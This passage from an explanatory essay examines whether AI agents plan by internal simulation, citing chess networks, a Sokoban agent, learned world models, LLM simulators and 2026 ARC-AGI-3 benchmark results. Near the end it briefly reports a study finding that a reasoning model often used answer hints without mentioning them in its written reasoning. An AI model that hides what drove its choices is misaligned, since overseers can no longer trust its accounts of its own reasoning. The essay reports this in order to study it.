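However, the robot looked only one action ahead in that comparison. For longer tasks, people did part of the planning by giving it extra pictures of intermediate goals, such as the hand holding the cup. The researchers also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well. A person can put a cup on a shelf without a photograph of each stage, even from an unfamiliar side of the room.

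### Strong chess without search

If an agent had to simulate to choose well, a chess program that never looked ahead should play badly. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested this in a 2024 paper first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They used Stockfish, a chess engine that searches ahead, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games. It made about 15 billion estimates at a twentieth of a second each, which is roughly 24 years of work for a single processor. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to give the same estimates without searching.

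The network estimates the chance of winning for every legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, far above most players, but its rating against other programs was considerably lower.

The network shows that an agent can play strong chess without simulating when it chooses a move, at least if something else has already done the simulating. Here, Stockfish had to search billions of times to produce the evaluations behind the network's estimates.

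In a winning position, the agent might rate several moves above 99 per cent and switch from one plan to another without ever delivering checkmate. The scores were nearly right, but an agent that has only scores can't tell whether it is making progress. A player who could see that one move gave mate in three would not have this problem. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish check the agent's choice whenever the five best moves all scored above 99 per cent.

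Even a network that answers in one pass may internally do something like looking ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network of another chess program, Leela. In positions with a single clear best line, they could read the best move two turns later from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy. When they disturbed the activity on the square involved in a future move, the network became much worse at choosing its present move.

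### A model-free agent that learned to plan

The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The worker can't pull, so pushing a box into the wrong corner early on can make a level impossible. The agent learned from rewards alone. Its designers gave it no world model and no search, although its network processes each position several times before it acts.

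Bush and colleagues looked for a plan in three stages:

1. They trained simple classifiers to read two things from the network's activity at each square: the direction from which the worker would next step onto it, and the direction in which the worker would next push a box off it. The classifiers succeeded much better than ones that saw only the picture of the level.
2. They watched how these predictions developed. The network extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and changed a route when it turned out to be a bad one.
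3. They altered the activity so that it represented a longer route than the agent would normally take. The agent then usually followed the longer route.

The third stage matters most because changing the agent's representation of the future changed its actions. The plans also appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to solve more levels when given extra time to compute, as one would expect if it used that time to plan.

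"Model-free" therefore describes how this agent learned, not how it chose its actions. Richens and colleagues cite the work alongside their theorem that general agents contain world models. The theorem alone doesn't show that any agent simulates, but this agent apparently does, in at least one game. Sokoban is an unusually favourable case, though, because the agent's network is laid out as a grid, like the game, and what happens on one square depends mostly on the squares around it. The same classifiers might detect nothing in an agent whose task lacks this structure, such as booking hotels.

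### Good predictions from a bad map

Language models learn to predict text, and people often take good predictions as a sign that a model has learned how the world works. Keyon Vafa and colleagues have tested this inference in small worlds whose workings they know.

In 2024, researchers trained networks on lists of turns from taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks gave legal directions almost every time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained impossible streets, some of which crossed over others. These errors hardly mattered on ordinary journeys. With random detours at just 1 per cent of turns, however, a network trained on the shortest routes completed only about two thirds of its journeys. Networks trained on random routes did much better, probably because their training included more wrong turns.

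In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted them almost perfectly. Newton's law of gravity makes the force between two bodies proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. If the network had learned this law, it should have been able to predict the forces after a little further training. After that training, it still predicted them badly, and the formulas that best described its answers made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

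Kepler predicted orbits before anyone knew the law of gravity, and a network can likewise have a good model for predicting orbits without having learned that law. The result still matters because an agent needs its model most when its goals or circumstances change, and these networks lost much of their accuracy when that happened. However, they were small networks trained on only one kind of data, so they provide weak evidence about current language models, which have also been trained on many explanations of gravity.

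### Giving a language model a simulator

Designers can give a language model a separate simulator instead of relying on what the model has learned about the world. For an agent that works on a computer, the simulator is often another language model that predicts the text the computer would return. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a simulator of this kind that imitates seven settings, including web pages, Android phones and software engineering. Its case for world models rests partly on the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

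In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), an agent drafts a series of calls to outside software, gets simulated replies, and revises the draft before making the real calls. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) reviews several such systems, including one that chooses how many steps to simulate, and concludes that predicting future observations can improve decisions.

The difficulty is getting the agent to use the predictions well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* illustrates its test with someone trapped in a room who can break down a reinforced door or crawl through a narrow air vent. Neither attempt can be undone, and nobody can tell by looking whether either will work. An agent that simulates both should choose the vent. A simulator should help with this kind of decision, but the agents in the test made poor use of it.

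*CivWorldBench* (2026) measured the effect on choices more directly, in a strategy game with cities, armies and taxes. The researchers compared plans from three sources: the agent's original plan, its own revision of that plan, and plans that a language model suggested after predicting what would happen in the game. They tried the plans, picked the best performers, and ran those again to get a fair score. Adding the predictor's plans raised the score by 2.36 points. Since the agent could already revise its own plan, the gain didn't come just from thinking again.

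But the trial runs had shown which plans were good, and an agent in a real war or negotiation doesn't get trial runs. So although the result shows that a simulator can suggest better options, it doesn't show that the agent could have picked them out beforehand.

Two cases from the same study show how advice can help or hurt. In one, the agent had mistaken a conditional probability of losing cities for a certainty. Its adviser, a version of Claude Opus, corrected the mistake and got the agent to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the agent fell behind in research. Opus and Sol produced larger estimated gains than the model Kimi, even though Kimi was better at forecasting trends. Opus and Sol were better at judging what opponents believed and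 which way an action would push events.

### Games with no instructions

In all these cases, the agent had a stated goal or a score to learn from. ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced with the ARC Prize Foundation, provides neither. It is a collection of small puzzle games in which a player sees a grid of coloured squares and a few possible actions, and has to find out by trying them what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game without instructions.

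The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the scoring works. For each level, the score is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{actions a person needs}}{\text{actions the agent needs}}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Trying every action is therefore a poor strategy. But an agent can simulate as much as needed between actions without lowering its score.

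Scores rose very quickly in 2026:

| Model | Month | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | Standard | about 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Keeps its reasoning between actions | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Keeps its reasoning between actions | 99.9% |

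In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor was the first model to reach 100 per cent. That would be a big advance if the model was tested under the standard conditions, but almost none if it was tested under the others.

Under the standard conditions, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. GPT-5.6 Sol's other result comes from OpenAI, which had the model keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old material instead of dropping it. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the standard conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if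 they are available to everyone and not made for the test.

So the same network can perform far below human level or close to it, depending on what information it retains. Even with the same knowledge of chess, a person would also play much worse if they forgot their reasoning after every move.

### Models that an agent writes down

Astra's notes are the best evidence that it builds a world model in these games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, describes a shorthand that the model invented as it played. One note recorded the turn and the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Others listed what each control did, or gave a sequence of changes to make to parts of a machine. Together, these notes contain a state, the effects of actions and a plan, which is most of what an agent needs to simulate a game internally.

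When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra built simulators. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. Another program compared predictions with what had happened. Anyone can read these programs, so there is little doubt that they simulate. ARC Prize rightly treats the results as the performance of the model and its tools together, since the people it tested had no such tools.

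Zeng, Wang and colleagues built their whole system around this method in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. A language model has to write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything it has seen so far, and use it to plan. With this system, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, compared with 13.33 per cent on its own. But the team reported its own results, reran games that scored below 80 and kept the better attempt. The model on its own also lost its reasoning after each action, so some of the gain may come from better memory rather than simulation.

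ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists more agents, also with self-reported scores on the public games:

| Agent | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| baseline1 | Writes and checks a program of the game, then plans with it | 99.0% |
| OPINE-World | One agent acts while another rewrites and tests a game engine | 78.4% |
| Read-Grep-Bash | Searches and analyses records of the game | 50.2% |
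| TELL | Keeps confirmed facts in a memory file | 43.9% |
| DreamTeam | Six agents build and revise a program of the game | 38.1% |

The two best agents in the table simulate, as does the worst, so having an executable model isn't enough to perform well. The worst agent also cost $18,000 to run, compared with $400 for baseline1. The agents may use different language models, so the table can't show how much of the difference between them comes from their methods.

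### Why the score doesn't show how an agent chose

An agent that solves a level in ten actions would get the same score whether it simulated the alternatives, recognised a familiar type of puzzle or followed a strategy that a person had built into it. ARC Prize illustrated the last possibility by entering its own agent in the community list, with as much human intelligence built in as possible, and it scored 95.3 per cent. Such strategies may not work at all on unfamiliar games. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with hand-made support and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

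Recognition is harder to rule out. Guanghan Ning tested Claude Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that in a game built from common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have discovered them by acting. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the model it replaced. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. People who have played many video games also guess the rules early, so this isn't cheating, but it is closer to the commuter's habits than to working out a new town from a map.

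Reading the agent's reasoning helps explain its results. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's staff went through 160 replays to find out how two earlier models had scored below half a per cent. But written reasoning can leave out what determined a choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues gave models hints to the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

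Astra's results leave the same uncertainty. When the model kept its reasoning between actions, it scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to none and 98.6 per cent with effort at maximum. Such details may have changed, since ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, as Constantin reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). If they hold, Astra needed very little extra deliberation to choose well, and any simulation it did must have happened mostly inside the network. Nobody has yet looked for simulation there as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. An easier experiment would be to change one rule in Astra's notes and see whether its next action changed to match.

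The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models, felt vindicated by the notes. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the robustness of this ability the key question and expected many problems in open-ended tasks. ARC Prize also says it isn't claiming that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. In ARC Prize's games, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. A player who has worked out the rules never has to weigh a small chance of disaster against a sure loss, or decide whether winning is worth the effort.
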